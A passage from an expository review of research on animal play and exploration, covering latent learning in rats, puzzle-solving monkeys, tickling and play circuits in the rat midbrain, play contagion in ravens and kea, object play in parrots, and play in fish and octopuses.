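An animal's choice of play partner is better evidence of whether play has a use. Young meerkats prefer partners of about their own age, size and ability. A pup trying to improve would be expected to do this, since it learns little from an opponent it always beats. But pups may simply find even matches more fun. Sharpe considered whether pups use such partners to assess themselves and found little evidence that they do. A better test would be to let a pup play one opponent until it wins easily, then see whether it moves on to a harder one or keeps choosing the same one.

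Experimenters could also provide the benefit without play, much as Perez and Feigenson showed infants the hole in the wall. Sharpe's later theory suggests a way to do this with rats, because mild stress early in life also makes an animal recover faster from frights as an adult. If rats that had already gained this steadiness from early stress played much less, that would be some evidence that rats play in order to gain it. If they played as much as ever, steadiness could still be why rats evolved to play, but it would not be the goal they pursue when they play.

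## Exploration without reward and play in mammals

For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists would have rejected the idea that a rat plays for the sake of playing. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the prevailing view was that outside rewards and punishments explain all behaviour. Clark Hull, who published the most influential version of this view in 1943, tied reward to bodily needs. In his theory, a rat repeats whatever has eased its hunger, thirst or pain, so it should learn nothing from wandering about an empty maze.

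### Learning a maze before there is food in it

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six T-shaped junctions, each with one dead-end arm. One group found food at the end every day and entered fewer dead ends over time. Another group found the food box empty for six days and ate later in their home cages. On the seventh day these rats still entered as many dead ends as on the first, according to Croake (1973), in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a review of such experiments. They found food in the box that day, and almost immediately they made as few errors as the rats that had always found food there. Blodgett called this latent learning.

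Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a similar experiment in 1930 with three groups of hungry rats in a maze of 14 junctions. One group was fed at the end of the maze from the first day and steadily improved. A second group was never fed there and improved little. The third group first found food there on the eleventh day. *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory, notes that this group caught up with the first and then ran even faster. These rats had apparently been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it until they were fed.

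A recent computer model makes it easier to see how this could work. In Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, a simulated rat keeps two separate records. One holds the number of visits it can expect to make to each place after a given action, with later visits counting for less. The other holds the reward at each place. The simulated rat combines them like this:

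value of an action = Σ (expected visits to a place × reward at that place)

Suppose that turning left at a junction leads to 0.8 expected visits to the food box and turning right leads to 0.3. While the box is empty, both turns are worth 0. If food worth 5 appears, turning left becomes worth 4 (0.8 × 5) and turning right 1.5 (0.3 × 5), although the simulated rat has learned nothing new about the maze. After 50 unrewarded runs in a copy of Tolman's maze, simulated rats found the reward more reliably and more quickly than simulated rats that had never been in the maze.

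The simulated rat has no curiosity and wanders because its program makes it try actions at random. Latent learning is therefore evidence that animals can learn without a reward, but not that they have a separate motive to explore. A rat might run through a maze because it is restless or looking for food, and learn the layout as it goes.

Defenders of the reward theory also looked for rewards that the experimenters had overlooked. One possibility was getting out of the maze, since Blodgett's and Tolman's rats left it from the food box even when the box was empty. Menezes and colleagues describe an experiment by Karn and Munn in which rats taken out at the empty food box later learned the route to food faster than rats taken out wherever they happened to be. But even this second group learned faster than rats that had not explored at all. In an experiment that Croake reviews, Buxton let rats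 spend three nights in a maze with 12 junctions, putting them in and taking them out at various points. After Buxton gave them a few bites in the food box and moved them to the start, they could find their way back to the food.

Leaving a dead end might be a reward too. When Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze for two days without food, the rats already tended to avoid the dead ends. Philip Jensen's *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957) tested a related explanation, that rats get tired of dead ends because they are confined in them. Rats that had explored a maze with dead ends for six hours had an advantage once there was food in it. Rats that had explored only the correct path had no advantage when dead ends were added for the test. Rats that had explored an open network of hexagons, with no dead ends and many routes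 to the food, had no advantage either.

These results are a problem for Tolman's view that rats form a map of the maze. But the groups were small, and a map is less useful where almost any route leads to the food. Also, the rats that knew only the correct path first encountered the dead ends during the test, and a curious rat would stop to investigate them.

An experiment by Sutherland and Linggard, also described by Menezes and colleagues, is a better test because a swimming pool has no dead ends. Rats had to find a platform hidden under the water. Some had previously been placed on a platform in the wrong part of the pool, and others had only swum in a different pool in another room. The misled rats were slower at first, presumably because they looked in the wrong place, but they soon overtook the others. Standing on a platform is a reward for a swimming rat, but a reward in the wrong place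 can't have taught them the right one, so they had probably learned something about the layout.

Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to the common claim that these experiments proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reward. His objection is fair, since a critic can always suggest another hidden reward. Tolman's idea of a cognitive map has also been questioned, and Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found that his famous result about rats taking shortcuts replicates poorly. But Croake concluded that latent learning survives careful controls, and Hull added a term for incentive to his own theory to try to explain it. The theory that rats learn only through food or relief did not survive in its original form.

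### Puzzles with nothing inside

Better evidence of a separate motive came from monkeys. In 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Kuenne Harlow and Donald Meyer reported on a two-week experiment with eight rhesus monkeys and a mechanical puzzle. To open the puzzle, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged cover. Nobody showed the monkeys how to do this or rewarded them for it. According to a summary by the Israeli firm Zviran, on days 13 and 14 the monkeys solved the puzzle within 60 seconds about two-thirds of the time.

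When the experimenters then put food in the puzzle, the monkeys made more errors and solved it less often. A monkey that can smell a raisin may tug at the cover before it has dealt with the pin, so this result doesn't prove that rewards destroy interest, though people often cite it as proof. The stronger evidence that monkeys explore without reward is that they had kept opening an empty puzzle for days.

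Harlow proposed a drive to manipulate things, on a par with hunger and thirst. But one can invent a drive for any behaviour, such as a crossword drive to explain why people do crosswords. A drive explains something only if we can say what arouses and satisfies it.

In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne thought that curiosity depends on how what an animal perceives compares with what it has met before or expects. Things are interesting because they are new, surprising, complex or have parts that don't fit together, so the same object can be fascinating at first and dull a few days later. He also distinguished specific exploration, in which an animal disturbed by something puzzling investigates until it is no longer puzzled, from diversive exploration, in which a bored animal looks for stimulation from almost any source.

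Specific exploration is goal-directed in the same way as a thermostat. The infants who lost interest in the toy when they saw the hole in the wall behaved as Berlyne would have predicted. Diversive exploration is closer to play. Berlyne thought that animals prefer a moderate level of arousal, so a bored monkey may also be regulating its arousal. But a puzzle, a rope or a quarrel with a neighbour could all raise it to the same level, so the goal explains why the monkey does something but hardly explains what it chooses to do.

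Harlow's monkeys lived in laboratory cages with little else to occupy them. On Berlyne's account, they might have ignored the puzzle in a forest.

### Play-fighting without a cortex

Curiosity about puzzles could be a product of the large primate cortex, the outer layer of the brain that mammals use for much of their planning and perception, but play-fighting does not seem to require a cortex. In the early 1990s, research groups led by Jaak Panksepp and Sergio Pellis removed the cortex from newborn rats, and the rats still play-fought as juveniles.

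A young rat starts a play-fight by trying to touch its partner's nape with its snout. The partner often rolls onto its back to protect the nape, and the attacker stands over it in a position called a pin. According to *Crying With Laughter*, a study of how individual rats respond to tickling, Panksepp adopted pins as a measure of play because he noticed that they last two or three seconds and are easy to count.

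By that measure, rats without a cortex played much less, but they attacked each other's napes about as often as intact rats did. Pellis and his colleagues found that the difference was mainly in defence. Intact juveniles usually roll fully over, whereas those without a cortex more often kept some of their feet on the ground, as adult rats do, which prevented the attacker from pinning them. Intact subordinates also adjust their play to a dominant partner, but rats without a cortex did not.

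Rats whose cortex was removed soon after birth kept the urge to play and most of the moves, but were somewhat worse at adjusting their play to their partners. Because the operation took place so early, other parts of the brain may have compensated. Rats without a cortex also eat, groom and mate, so the result places play among a rat's basic behaviours but doesn't show that play has its own brain circuits.

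### A midbrain region for play and tickling

The search for that machinery has led to the periaqueductal gray, a region around the fluid-filled channel in the midbrain. In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray*, Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) studied this region in rats that played with a human hand. When someone tickles young rats, they chirp at about 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear, and they will chase the hand around. More ticklish rats tend to be more playful.

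The researchers injected four rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, or with salt water. After muscimol, the rats chirped less when tickled and were less inclined to chase the hand. Tickling on the belly, the stronger stimulus, still produced some chirps, so the rats had not lost the ability to chirp. A local anaesthetic had similar effects in six rats, but it also changed how they moved.

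Recordings from single neurons were more informative. A rat being tickled feels strong touch but moves little, while a rat chasing a hand runs and feels no touch from it. A neuron that fires more during both is therefore unlikely to be signalling touch or movement. Of 82 neurons tested during the chase, 41 fired more than at rest, 10 fired less and 31 did not change. Sixteen neurons responded strongly to both the chase and belly tickling. They were concentrated in the lateral columns, which run lengthwise along each side of the region.

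The researchers also tickled rats on a raised platform under bright lights, which makes rats anxious. The rats chirped much less, and the median firing rate of 15 strongly responsive neurons fell from 11.1 to 9.2 spikes a second, a modest but consistent drop. Anxiety normally makes rats more aroused, so the neurons' firing can't simply reflect arousal. It seems to fit Burghardt's requirement that a playing animal be at ease.

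Finally, Gloveli and colleagues gave some rats a light-sensitive protein so that the researchers could switch off the lateral columns for ten seconds at a time. With the light on, these rats chirped less when tickled and spent less time playing with other rats than control rats did. This is the most direct evidence that play needs the lateral columns, but the test of play with other rats used only three rats with the protein. The statistical test of whether the light affected the two groups differently also missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.089), although the comparison during the lit period met it.

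Even if larger experiments confirm the result, the periaqueductal gray is not a play centre. *The integrated brain network that controls respiration* lists its roles in defence, sex, pain, itching, coughing and emotional sounds such as laughing and crying. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* reports that, in people, tickling and laughter activate it along with parts of the brain's reward system. Like the legs, a brain region can be necessary for play without being specific to it.

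### Rats that play hide-and-seek

In 2019 Annika Reinhold and colleagues, from the same Berlin laboratory, reported teaching rats to play hide-and-seek with a person in a room of about 30 square metres. Six adolescent males took part. If the experimenter shut the rat in a box at the start, it was the rat's turn to seek. She then hid and opened the box by remote control. If she left the box open and crouched beside it, the rat had to go and hide until she found it. When one found the other, the experimenter tickled the rat, stroked it or let it wrestle with her hand, but she never gave it food for playing.

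Within about two weeks, all six rats had learned to seek and five had learned to hide. When hiding, they preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones and kept quiet, although they chirped often when seeking. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded when the box closed, which signaled the rat's role. The cortex may well matter for a game with roles, even if rats can wrestle without a cortex.

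After being found, rats often ran off and hid again, which delayed the tickling and so was a poor strategy if tickling was all they wanted. The researchers saw this as a sign that the rats enjoyed the game, but it may also have been a habit left over from training, or the rats may have enjoyed the chase that followed. Gloveli and colleagues mention an informal observation that rats seem frustrated when human players break the rules, for example by not hiding properly. An experimenter could test this by hiding badly in half the rounds and giving the same amount of tickling in all of them. A rat that cares only about finding the person should welcome the easy rounds.

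### Teasing and pretending in apes

Apes play with what others expect. In 2024 Isabelle Laumer and colleagues described 18 kinds of teasing in about 75 hours of video of captive chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. A young ape might poke an adult in the back and jump away, pull its hair, or repeatedly swing a rope in front of its face. The teaser usually watched the target's face for a reaction. If the target didn't react, the teaser repeated the act or tried something more annoying.

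Like Romeo at the wall, the ape tried another way of getting a reaction when one failed. It is therefore reasonable to treat the reaction as its goal, and one could even estimate a search efficiency for teasing. It is much harder to say what a young ape gains from irritating an adult. It could be learning how far it can go with that adult, or it could simply enjoy teasing. The videos can't distinguish between these explanations because they came from a few zoo groups and nobody manipulated the adults' reactions.

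Pretence also requires the player to keep track of something that isn't there. In a study published in 2026, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye tested this with Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to answer spoken questions by pointing. The experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to tip one out, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He chose the cup that should still have held juice in about two-thirds of the trials, where guessing would give half. He did about as well with imaginary grapes.

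When Kanzi could choose between a cup of real juice and one of pretend juice, he usually chose the real one, which suggests he didn't think the pretend juice was real. He might have avoided whichever cup the experimenter had just tipped, without imagining anything in the other, but the grapes make this less likely. Kanzi was also only one ape, with a highly unusual upbringing. The experiment is evidence that an ape can follow a pretence, but because the experimenter started it, the experiment doesn't show how often apes start one themselves.

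### Is play just another reward?

A defender of the reward theory can accept nearly all of this and add to the list of rewards. Rats like being touched, monkeys like novelty, and apes like getting a reaction. On this view, animals play to get these rewards, just as they work for food.

Stroking rats gently, without tickling them, also makes them chirp. *Post-weaning stroking stimuli induce affiliative behavior toward humans and influence brain activity* reports an average of 371 chirps from one group of females during stroking, and 69 from a comparable group of males in an earlier experiment. A chirp is therefore a sign that the rat likes what is happening, not specifically that it is playing. Rats also do not seem to need much experience of play to enjoy tickling. In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, rats that had grown up with less opportunity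 to play responded to tickling as positively as others. The researchers suggest that a tickled rat only has to accept being touched, whereas a rat playing with another has to judge what its partner is doing and respond. If so, results about tickling may not hold for play-fighting.

The rats' hand-chasing is harder to explain by touch, because the same neurons fired when nothing was touching the rats. But they may have been looking forward to being tickled. People who expect to be tickled show activity in the reward system before anyone touches them. Researchers could test whether anticipation explains the chasing by raising rats that chase the hand but are never tickled, and seeing whether they lose interest.

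A short film of three captive dolphins is some evidence against another possible explanation, that possessing a toy is the reward for playing with it. In *Social object play between captive bottlenose and Risso's dolphins*, Ikeda, Komaba and colleagues (2018) counted 37 changes of possession of a ball in seven minutes. Niha, the highest-ranking dolphin, let the lowest-ranking one have the ball after 12 of its 16 requests. She could presumably have kept it, so if she wanted anything from the ball, it was probably the exchange, though a single game can't establish that.

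The claim that play is "just another reward" can mean two things. It can mean that animals play to get something else, such as touch. Experimenters could test this, since animals should then play less when they can have plenty of touch without playing. Or it can mean that playing is itself rewarding. The evidence supports this, since rats will learn a maze for a chance to play, and Gloveli and colleagues regard the dopamine system, which is also involved in the reward from food, as crucial to keeping play going. But this second claim is hardly an objection to the view that animals play for the sake of playing, because the two claims mean the same thing.

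Evidence of separate circuits would help explain what motivates play. If a rat has neurons that drive play but not feeding or fighting, its desire to play is probably not a form of hunger or aggression. Such neurons would not show that play is useful, since a circuit could persist as a by-product of something else. They also would not show that play lies outside problem solving, since hunger has its own circuits and hungry rats solve problems to get food.

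Nobody has yet shown that the neurons in the lateral columns are specific to play, even in this limited sense. The periaqueductal gray also helps control attack and escape, and a play-fight uses many of the same movements as a real one. Gloveli and colleagues recorded during touch, tickling, chasing and fright, but not during a serious fight. If the neurons that fire when a rat chases a hand also fire when it attacks an intruder, they may control pursuit or wrestling in general. If they don't fire during an attack, the case that play has its own motive will be much stronger.

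## Play and exploration in birds

Rats, monkeys and apes may all have inherited play from one early mammal, so its presence in all three is weak evidence that play tends to evolve. Birds are a better test, because their line split from that of mammals over 300 million years ago. Kaplan (2020), in *Play behaviour, not tool using, relates to brain mass*, counts reports of play in only 13 of the 40 orders of birds. Play with companions is known in just three: parrots, perching birds (which include crows and ravens), and hornbills and their relatives. If the common ancestor of birds and mammals played, most orders of birds must have lost it. A simpler explanation is that play evolved independently in a few of them. However, researchers have closely watched very few species in the tropics and the southern hemisphere, where most birds live.

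Parrots and crows are also unusually good at solving problems. If play and problem-solving evolved together in both birds and mammals, they are probably connected.

### Which behaviour counts as play

Common ravens romp in snow, play tug-of-war and hang upside down with an object in the beak. A raven that hangs upside down with a stick does so unprompted, gets no food or safety from it, and holds a posture that is no use for feeding. This meets Burghardt's criteria for play fairly clearly, provided that the bird is at ease and varies what it does. Pecking the same object over and over in a fixed way does not meet them. Ravens also do this when upset, so researchers in Vienna do not count it as play.

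Most studies of raven play used captive birds, which have time to spare. In *Patterns of object play behaviour and its functional implications*, Bapat, Kempf and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,257 short observations of 163 free-flying ravens at an Austrian wildlife park. The birds played with objects in 12% of the observations. Play declined with age, but about half of the adults played at least once. All the birds played less in summer, when juveniles join the flock and probably face more aggression. This summer decline would fit the criterion that animals play when they are at ease, though the weather could also explain it.

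Ravens played longer with bones, feathers, plastic bottles and babies' dummies than with leaves, sticks and stones. Bapat and colleagues think this is because the first group is rarer and the birds have more to learn about it. But the objects in that group may just be better toys. Object play was often social. In 116 of 270 bouts of handling, another raven became involved, for example by stealing the object or pulling at it too.

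Kea, the mountain parrots of New Zealand, loop and chase each other in the air, toss objects to one another and lie on their backs to invite a tussle. In Gruber (2017), *Kea playfulness is contagious, study finds*, Raoul Schwing, who studies kea, says they keep mountaineers awake by rolling stones down the metal roofs of huts. Kea also strip the rubber from parked cars, which is harder to classify as play because they eat almost anything and often find food by pulling things apart.

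Little corellas, a kind of cockatoo, hang from a thin branch by both feet and swing as far as they can. Kaplan describes two of them wrestling over a dead leaf, and reports that birds in such fights often forget the prize and are soon feeding side by side. The leaf is worthless and the fight ends peacefully, so this is a good case of play. Male palm cockatoos drum on trees with sticks as a courtship and territorial display. The drumming looks at least as playful as the corellas' behavior, but it is functional, so it fails the first criterion for play, as the munia's song probably does.

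New Caledonian crows use sticks to get insects out of holes. Their young start handling and poking twigs about a week after they first wander out of the nest, long before they can feed themselves this way. The behaviour meets the timing criterion for play and isn't yet fully functional. It is less clear whether the young crows do it for its own sake, since they may be trying to get food and failing.

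### Catching a playful mood

Experiments on contagion could test Bateson's idea that one playful mood lies behind different kinds of play. A bird that sees others playing with objects should also play with objects if it is only copying them, but it might play in some other way if it catches their mood.

Wenig, Boucherie and Bugnyar (2021), in *Early evidence for emotional play contagion in juvenile ravens*, tested ten hand-raised ravens at three months old and again at six months. In each trial, a wire mesh separated one raven from the other nine, but they could still see and hear each other. After ten minutes, the researchers put a "playground", a board with movable tubes and ten loose coloured objects, on one side of the mesh for 20 minutes. Any bird on the other side could only watch.

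Over 38 trials, the ravens that were watching became more likely to jump, hang upside down or fly back and forth, and more likely to play with each other. They did not become more likely to play with objects, although they had sticks and other objects within reach. In 23 of the 27 trials in which a watching bird played, it began with locomotor play. In ten control trials with the playground in an empty compartment, the ravens played little. Wenig and colleagues concluded that the birds had caught a mood rather than copied.

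The effect was small. Locomotor play rose from an average of 0.9 seconds in the ten minutes before to 2.9 seconds in the 20 minutes of watching, and most birds in most trials did not play at all. Frustration could also account for part of the increase. A raven that sees others with toys it can't reach may become restless, and the researchers counted repeated flights between the same two places as play. The test with the empty compartment doesn't rule this out, because no rival had the toys. Frustration doesn't explain as well why the birds played together more, but a general playful mood should arguably have increased object play too.

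Schwing and his colleagues avoided this difficulty in a 2017 experiment with wild kea because their birds had no playmates or toys to envy. Kea make a distinctive warble when they play. The researchers played recordings of this call through a speaker at Arthur's Pass in the Southern Alps for five minutes at a time, as Masterson reports in *New Zealand parrots enjoy a good laugh*. For comparison, they played other kea calls, the call of a South Island robin and a plain tone.

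*These Parrots Can Make Other Parrots 'Laugh'* (Bates, 2017) reports that kea of both sexes played more, and for longer, when they heard the play call than when they heard the other sounds. Many started a game with a bird next to them that had not been playing, or played alone in the air or with an object, rather than joining a game already under way. Schwing and Amelia Wein's summary of the work in TheScienceBreaker, *‘Laughing’ together*, describes the increase as large but gives no figures. It adds that kea looked for the source of the call no more than they did for the source of the tone, so they do not seem to have taken the call as an invitation.

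One call led to play in the air, with objects and with companions, as Bateson's idea of a single mood predicts. If it had set off only chases, that would have counted against his idea. The call may instead signal to a kea that it is safe to play. The other kea calls control for this only if they are equally reassuring. Not all playful animals show this kind of contagion. The review *Laughter, play faces and mimicry in animals* notes that recordings of chimpanzee laughter had no comparable effect on chimpanzees.

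The kea result is hard to explain if animals play because they want information. The birds had heard the call many times before, and it gave them nothing new to investigate. After hearing it, many of them played with a companion or performed aerobatics, which are not obvious ways to find anything out. This makes it harder to argue that the call only affects when a kea explores.

### What birds learn from handling things

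Play may teach birds things they were not trying to learn. In *Function and flexibility of object exploration in kea and New Caledonian crows*, Lambert, Schiestl and colleagues (2017) tested this possibility with eight captive kea and six wild-caught crows. Kea explore a great deal but do not use tools in the wild, whereas the crows make and use them.

The researchers made sets of 20 objects that differed in a way the birds could not see. Half of the ropes in one set had a wire inside, which made them stiff enough to move food that was out of reach. In another set, half of the blocks (small clay balls for the crows) were heavy enough to collapse a platform in a box and release food. A visible feature matched the hidden one, so all the stiff ropes might be yellow and all the limp ones blue.

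Each bird had at least ten minutes to explore half of a set of objects without reward. It then learned the task with different objects, such as a wooden stick and a piece of string. Next it explored the rest of the set with the baited apparatus in view. Finally, it chose ten times between a useful object and a useless one. The first object it touched counted as its choice, so it could not find out which one was useful by handling them first.

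Four of 12 birds chose correctly at least nine times out of ten with the ropes. None of 13 did so with the blocks, which had been marked by pattern. When the researchers made new blocks marked by colour, four of 11 birds succeeded. The researchers then gave 11 birds a new set without letting them explore it, and these birds chose correctly 50% of the time, compared with 73% after exploring.

That difference is probably exaggerated. For the comparison, the researchers used the set on which each species had the most successful birds, and a group's best result is usually better than its result on a repeat test. Two of the five birds that had succeeded after exploring also got eight out of ten right without exploring, one short of the passing score. The result is reasonable evidence that some birds learn about objects by handling them, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

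The birds did not explore more, or differently, once their food depended on weight or stiffness, although they should have if they had been exploring in order to learn. Kea spent 29% of the time exploring before they learned the task and 26% afterwards, and crows spent 4% and 3%. Wild capuchin monkeys, by contrast, tap or move stones before choosing one as a nutcracker if they can't judge its weight by eye. The infants in Perez and Feigenson's experiments also changed what they did when there was something to explain.

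By James's test, then, the birds do not seem to be seeking information. The evidence is limited, because a kea learns how heavy a block is by lifting it once and has no reason to lift it more often. This could also explain why birds that explored more chose no better. Kea explored about nine times as much as the crows and did equally well.

### Putting things together

How a bird handles objects may matter more than how long it handles them. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026), a review of 47 studies, compares young New Caledonian crows with young ravens. The two species handle objects for similar amounts of time, but the crows combine them much more often, for instance by poking one into a hole, while the ravens mostly hide them. Only the crows grow up to use tools in the wild. The comparison is partly circular, though, because much of crows' tool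 use consists of poking sticks into holes.

Auersperg, Oswald and colleagues (2014), in *Unrewarded Object Combinations in Captive Parrots*, compared seven parrot species, most of which do not use tools in the wild. They put wooden balls, cubes, rings and sticks in the birds' aviaries, and boards fitted with tubes, holes and poles. Each species had 15 half-hour sessions, and no bird got food for anything it did.

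| Species | Birds | Combining objects |
|---|---|---|
| Goffin's cockatoo | 14 | Most often; the only species to combine three loose objects |
| Palm cockatoo | 2 | Often, almost all by one bird |
| Kea | 14 | Less often, but frequently put objects into tubes |
| African grey parrot | 10 | Only two hand-raised birds, one of them often |
| Yellow-billed amazon | 15 | Rarely |
| Black-billed amazon | 6 | Never, though they handled the objects |
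| Burrowing parakeet | 12 | Never touched the objects |

The species that combined objects most were those already known for using tools or solving mechanical problems. Most of the kea had earned food in earlier experiments by putting things into tubes, but one young kea without this training did it 53 times, more than the average for the other kea. Training is therefore unlikely to explain why the kea did this.

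Upbringing is harder to rule out. All the Goffin's cockatoos were hand-raised and most were young. Among the grey parrots, only hand-raised birds took much interest, and most of the others never left their perches. Auersperg and colleagues also relied on what was known about each species' problem-solving instead of measuring it in this experiment. Researchers tend to choose bold, inquisitive birds for problem-solving studies, so a shy species may lack a reputation for cleverness only because nobody has tested it.

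*Flexibility in Problem Solving and Tool Use* (2011) compares kea and New Caledonian crows on a box from which they could get food in four ways. In the first session, every kea used at least two methods, while no crow used more than one. Kea were also quicker to switch when the researchers blocked a method that had worked, but the crows were faster at the method that used a stick. The researchers attributed much of the difference to the crows' wariness of new things and the kea's readiness to handle them. This shows that exploring helps a bird while it is solving a problem, but not that a bird that has played more beforehand will do better.

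### Brain size, play and tools

A comparison across many species could show whether the pattern holds beyond the few often studied in laboratories. Kaplan began with 145 species of Australian bird and dropped nearly half for lack of data on lifespan or play. Of the remaining 77 species, 35 were known to play and 42 were not. The species known to play had brains averaging 7.3 grams, against 3.6 grams for the others. Their brains were also larger relative to body size, and species that play with companions had the largest relative brain size. The 26 tool-using species did not differ reliably in relative brain size from 48 that use no tools.

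Kaplan suggests that earlier studies may have linked brain size to tool use when the real link is with play, because many tool users also play. This is a useful warning, but Kaplan's measure of relative brain size, the logarithm of brain mass divided by the logarithm of body mass, is poor because the ranking of birds can change with the unit of mass. In grams, the unit Kaplan uses, a 10-gram bird with a 0.5-gram brain scores −0.30 and a 1,000-gram bird with a 10-gram brain scores 0.33, even though the brain makes up 5% of the small bird and only 1% of the large one. In milligrams, the small bird scores slightly higher, at 0.675 to 0.667.

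A score that depends on the units cannot be a sound measure of relative brain size, and when calculated in grams, this one favours heavy birds. Players and non-players had similar average weights, 381 and 403 grams. But the non-players' weights varied much more, so their average may combine many small species with a few very heavy ones that raise it.

Related species also tend to have similar brains and habits because they inherited both, but Kaplan's tests treat each species as an independent case. Kaplan did test parrots separately from the other birds and found that players had larger brains in both groups, which partly addresses this problem. "Non-player" can also mean a species in which nobody has noticed play. People are more likely to have noticed it in the large, long-lived parrots they keep as pets.

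Other comparisons do link tool use to brain size. Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, cite research in which tool-using birds had larger brains on average than other birds, and a relatively larger nidopallium, a region that performs some of the functions of the mammalian cortex. Kaplan's result may be specific to Australia or to the method of measurement, so it is too early to say that play is linked to brain size and tool use is not.

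Brain size is only an indirect measure of problem-solving ability. According to the review *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, birds with larger brains, and with more neurons in the outer forebrain, innovate more. But even if play and innovation both correlate with brain size, they may not correlate with each other. To find out whether playful species are better at solving problems, researchers would have to give the same problems to many playful and unplayful species.

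### Playful species and playful individuals

Across species, the best evidence is for a narrow link between combining objects in play and using tools and mechanical devices. One exception is the woodpecker finch of the Galápagos, which pries insects out of crevices with twigs. It catches half of its prey this way in dry periods, yet Kaplan classes it as a bird that does not play. Kaplan also cites a study in which it did no better on cognitive tasks than a related finch that neither plays nor uses tools.

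Colbourne and Auersperg propose that tool use always begins with an inborn motive to combine objects, in digger wasps as well as in chimpanzees. This could be consistent with the woodpecker finch, which develops basic tool use even if it grows up without seeing an adult use a tool. If the hypothesis is right, tool use would be connected with combining objects, whether or not the animal does so in play, and might be unrelated to chasing, swinging and wrestling.

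Evidence about individual birds is scarcer, but it matters more for the dispute about intelligence. A large brain or a long childhood could make a species both playful and clever even if play contributed nothing to its cleverness. These traits vary much less within a species, so if play improves problem-solving, the birds that play more should solve problems better. Lambert and colleagues did not find this in their experiment, but they tested only 14 birds and measured exploration over a few sessions rather than how much each bird had played while growing up.

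A stronger test would be to raise some young Goffin's cockatoos with loose objects they could combine and others with the same objects fixed in place, then give both groups a new mechanical problem. If the groups did equally well, combining objects, the cockatoos' most elaborate form of play, would have made no difference to their scores, and anyone who considers it part of their intelligence would need another way to measure it.

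## Evidence of play in reptiles, fish, octopuses and insects

Cockatoos and ravens have large brains for their size and parents that feed them while they learn. If play depended on either, it would be rare in reptiles and fish and missing in insects. Researchers long assumed this was the case. Jarmoluk and Pelled (2025) recall in *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* that when scientists began studying play, they thought only mammals and perhaps birds were capable of it.

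Observers had already reported play in other animals. In 1810, for example, Pierre Huber described what looked like play-fighting among ants. But nobody could say how to tell it from real fighting. Burghardt's five criteria helped because an observer can apply most of them without judging whether the animal is having fun.

*Gills Just Want to Have Fun* (Eisenbeiser, Serbe-Kamp and colleagues, 2022) dates the split between the ancestors of land vertebrates and those of ray-finned fishes to about 450 million years ago, and the split between vertebrates and invertebrates to about 550 million years ago. If bees play, then play either evolved before vertebrates and invertebrates split or evolved more than once.

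Most of the evidence from reptiles comes from observations of a few animals. Eisenbeiser and colleagues list tug-of-war and early sexual play in turtles, and object play in alligators, crocodiles, geckos and monitor lizards, the family that includes the Komodo dragon, which has been seen shaking shoes. One of the gecko reports comes from an experiment in space, an abnormal setting for the animal. Such reports can show that a behaviour looks like play, but they seldom rule out other explanations.

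### Cichlids and a thermometer

James Murphy, who studies reptiles and amphibians at the National Zoo in Washington, also keeps fish at home. According to Science News Explores' *Fish just wanna have fun*, he removed a male cichlid from an aquarium because it was attacking other cichlids. In its new tank, it left the small fish of other species alone, but it soon began repeatedly striking a thermometer with a weighted base that made it bounce upright when knocked over.

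Burghardt urged Murphy to set up a camera, and in 2015 they and Vladimir Dinets described three white-spotted cichlids that repeatedly knocked thermometers about. The behaviour fits the criteria for play fairly well. The fish got no food or safety from the thermometers, nobody had trained them to do it, and they kept coming back. Burghardt thought the fish stayed interested because the thermometers sprang back up, as many children's toys do.

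The obvious alternative explanation is misplaced aggression. The first fish had attacked cichlids before and no longer had any to attack, so it may have used the thermometer as a substitute, much as Bateson thinks stressed horses use rough games as an outlet. Burghardt and his colleagues reported that the striking did not depend on whether food was present, or on whether other fish were in the tank or visible in the next one. This is evidence against both aggression and foraging, but three fish are too few to rule out either. It would also help to know how the fish reacted to a thermometer that stayed down, which should satisfy a fish trying to drive off a rival but bore one that enjoyed the rebound.

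Few fish play with thermometers. Murphy had kept dozens of species with an identical thermometer, and Discover's *Fish want to play too* reports that only this one played with it. Eisenbeiser and colleagues then put self-righting thermometers in the tanks of three other males of that species and saw no interest in ten weeks. Burghardt and his co-authors warned that "labeling a behavior as play does not explain it".

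Eisenbeiser and colleagues had more success shining laser pointers into pet-shop aquariums. Fish of 58 out of 66 species reacted, 15 of them by tracking or chasing the dot for five seconds or more. This is weaker evidence of play despite the larger numbers, because a person moves the dot and the fish may only be responding to something that moves like prey or an intruder. Wild anemonefish lunge at a laser dot circling their anemone, which the researchers who tested them interpreted as territorial defence. A group of tiger barbs also grew less interested after about two weeks of daily sessions, as one would expect if they had been investigating something new.

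### Octopuses and a loose cap

Jarmoluk and Pelled kept nine wild-caught octopuses in separate tanks for an average of about three months. They trained the octopuses to take shrimp out of a test tube that was first uncapped, then loosely capped and finally screwed shut. Three octopuses learned to unscrew the cap, and only those three ever had a detached cap in the tank.

All three octopuses played with the cap. They let it float up into the current, reached out to catch it as it drifted past, pulled it in and released it again. The researchers counted this as play only if the animal did it more than five times without a break. They saw one such bout in one octopus, two in another and five in the third.

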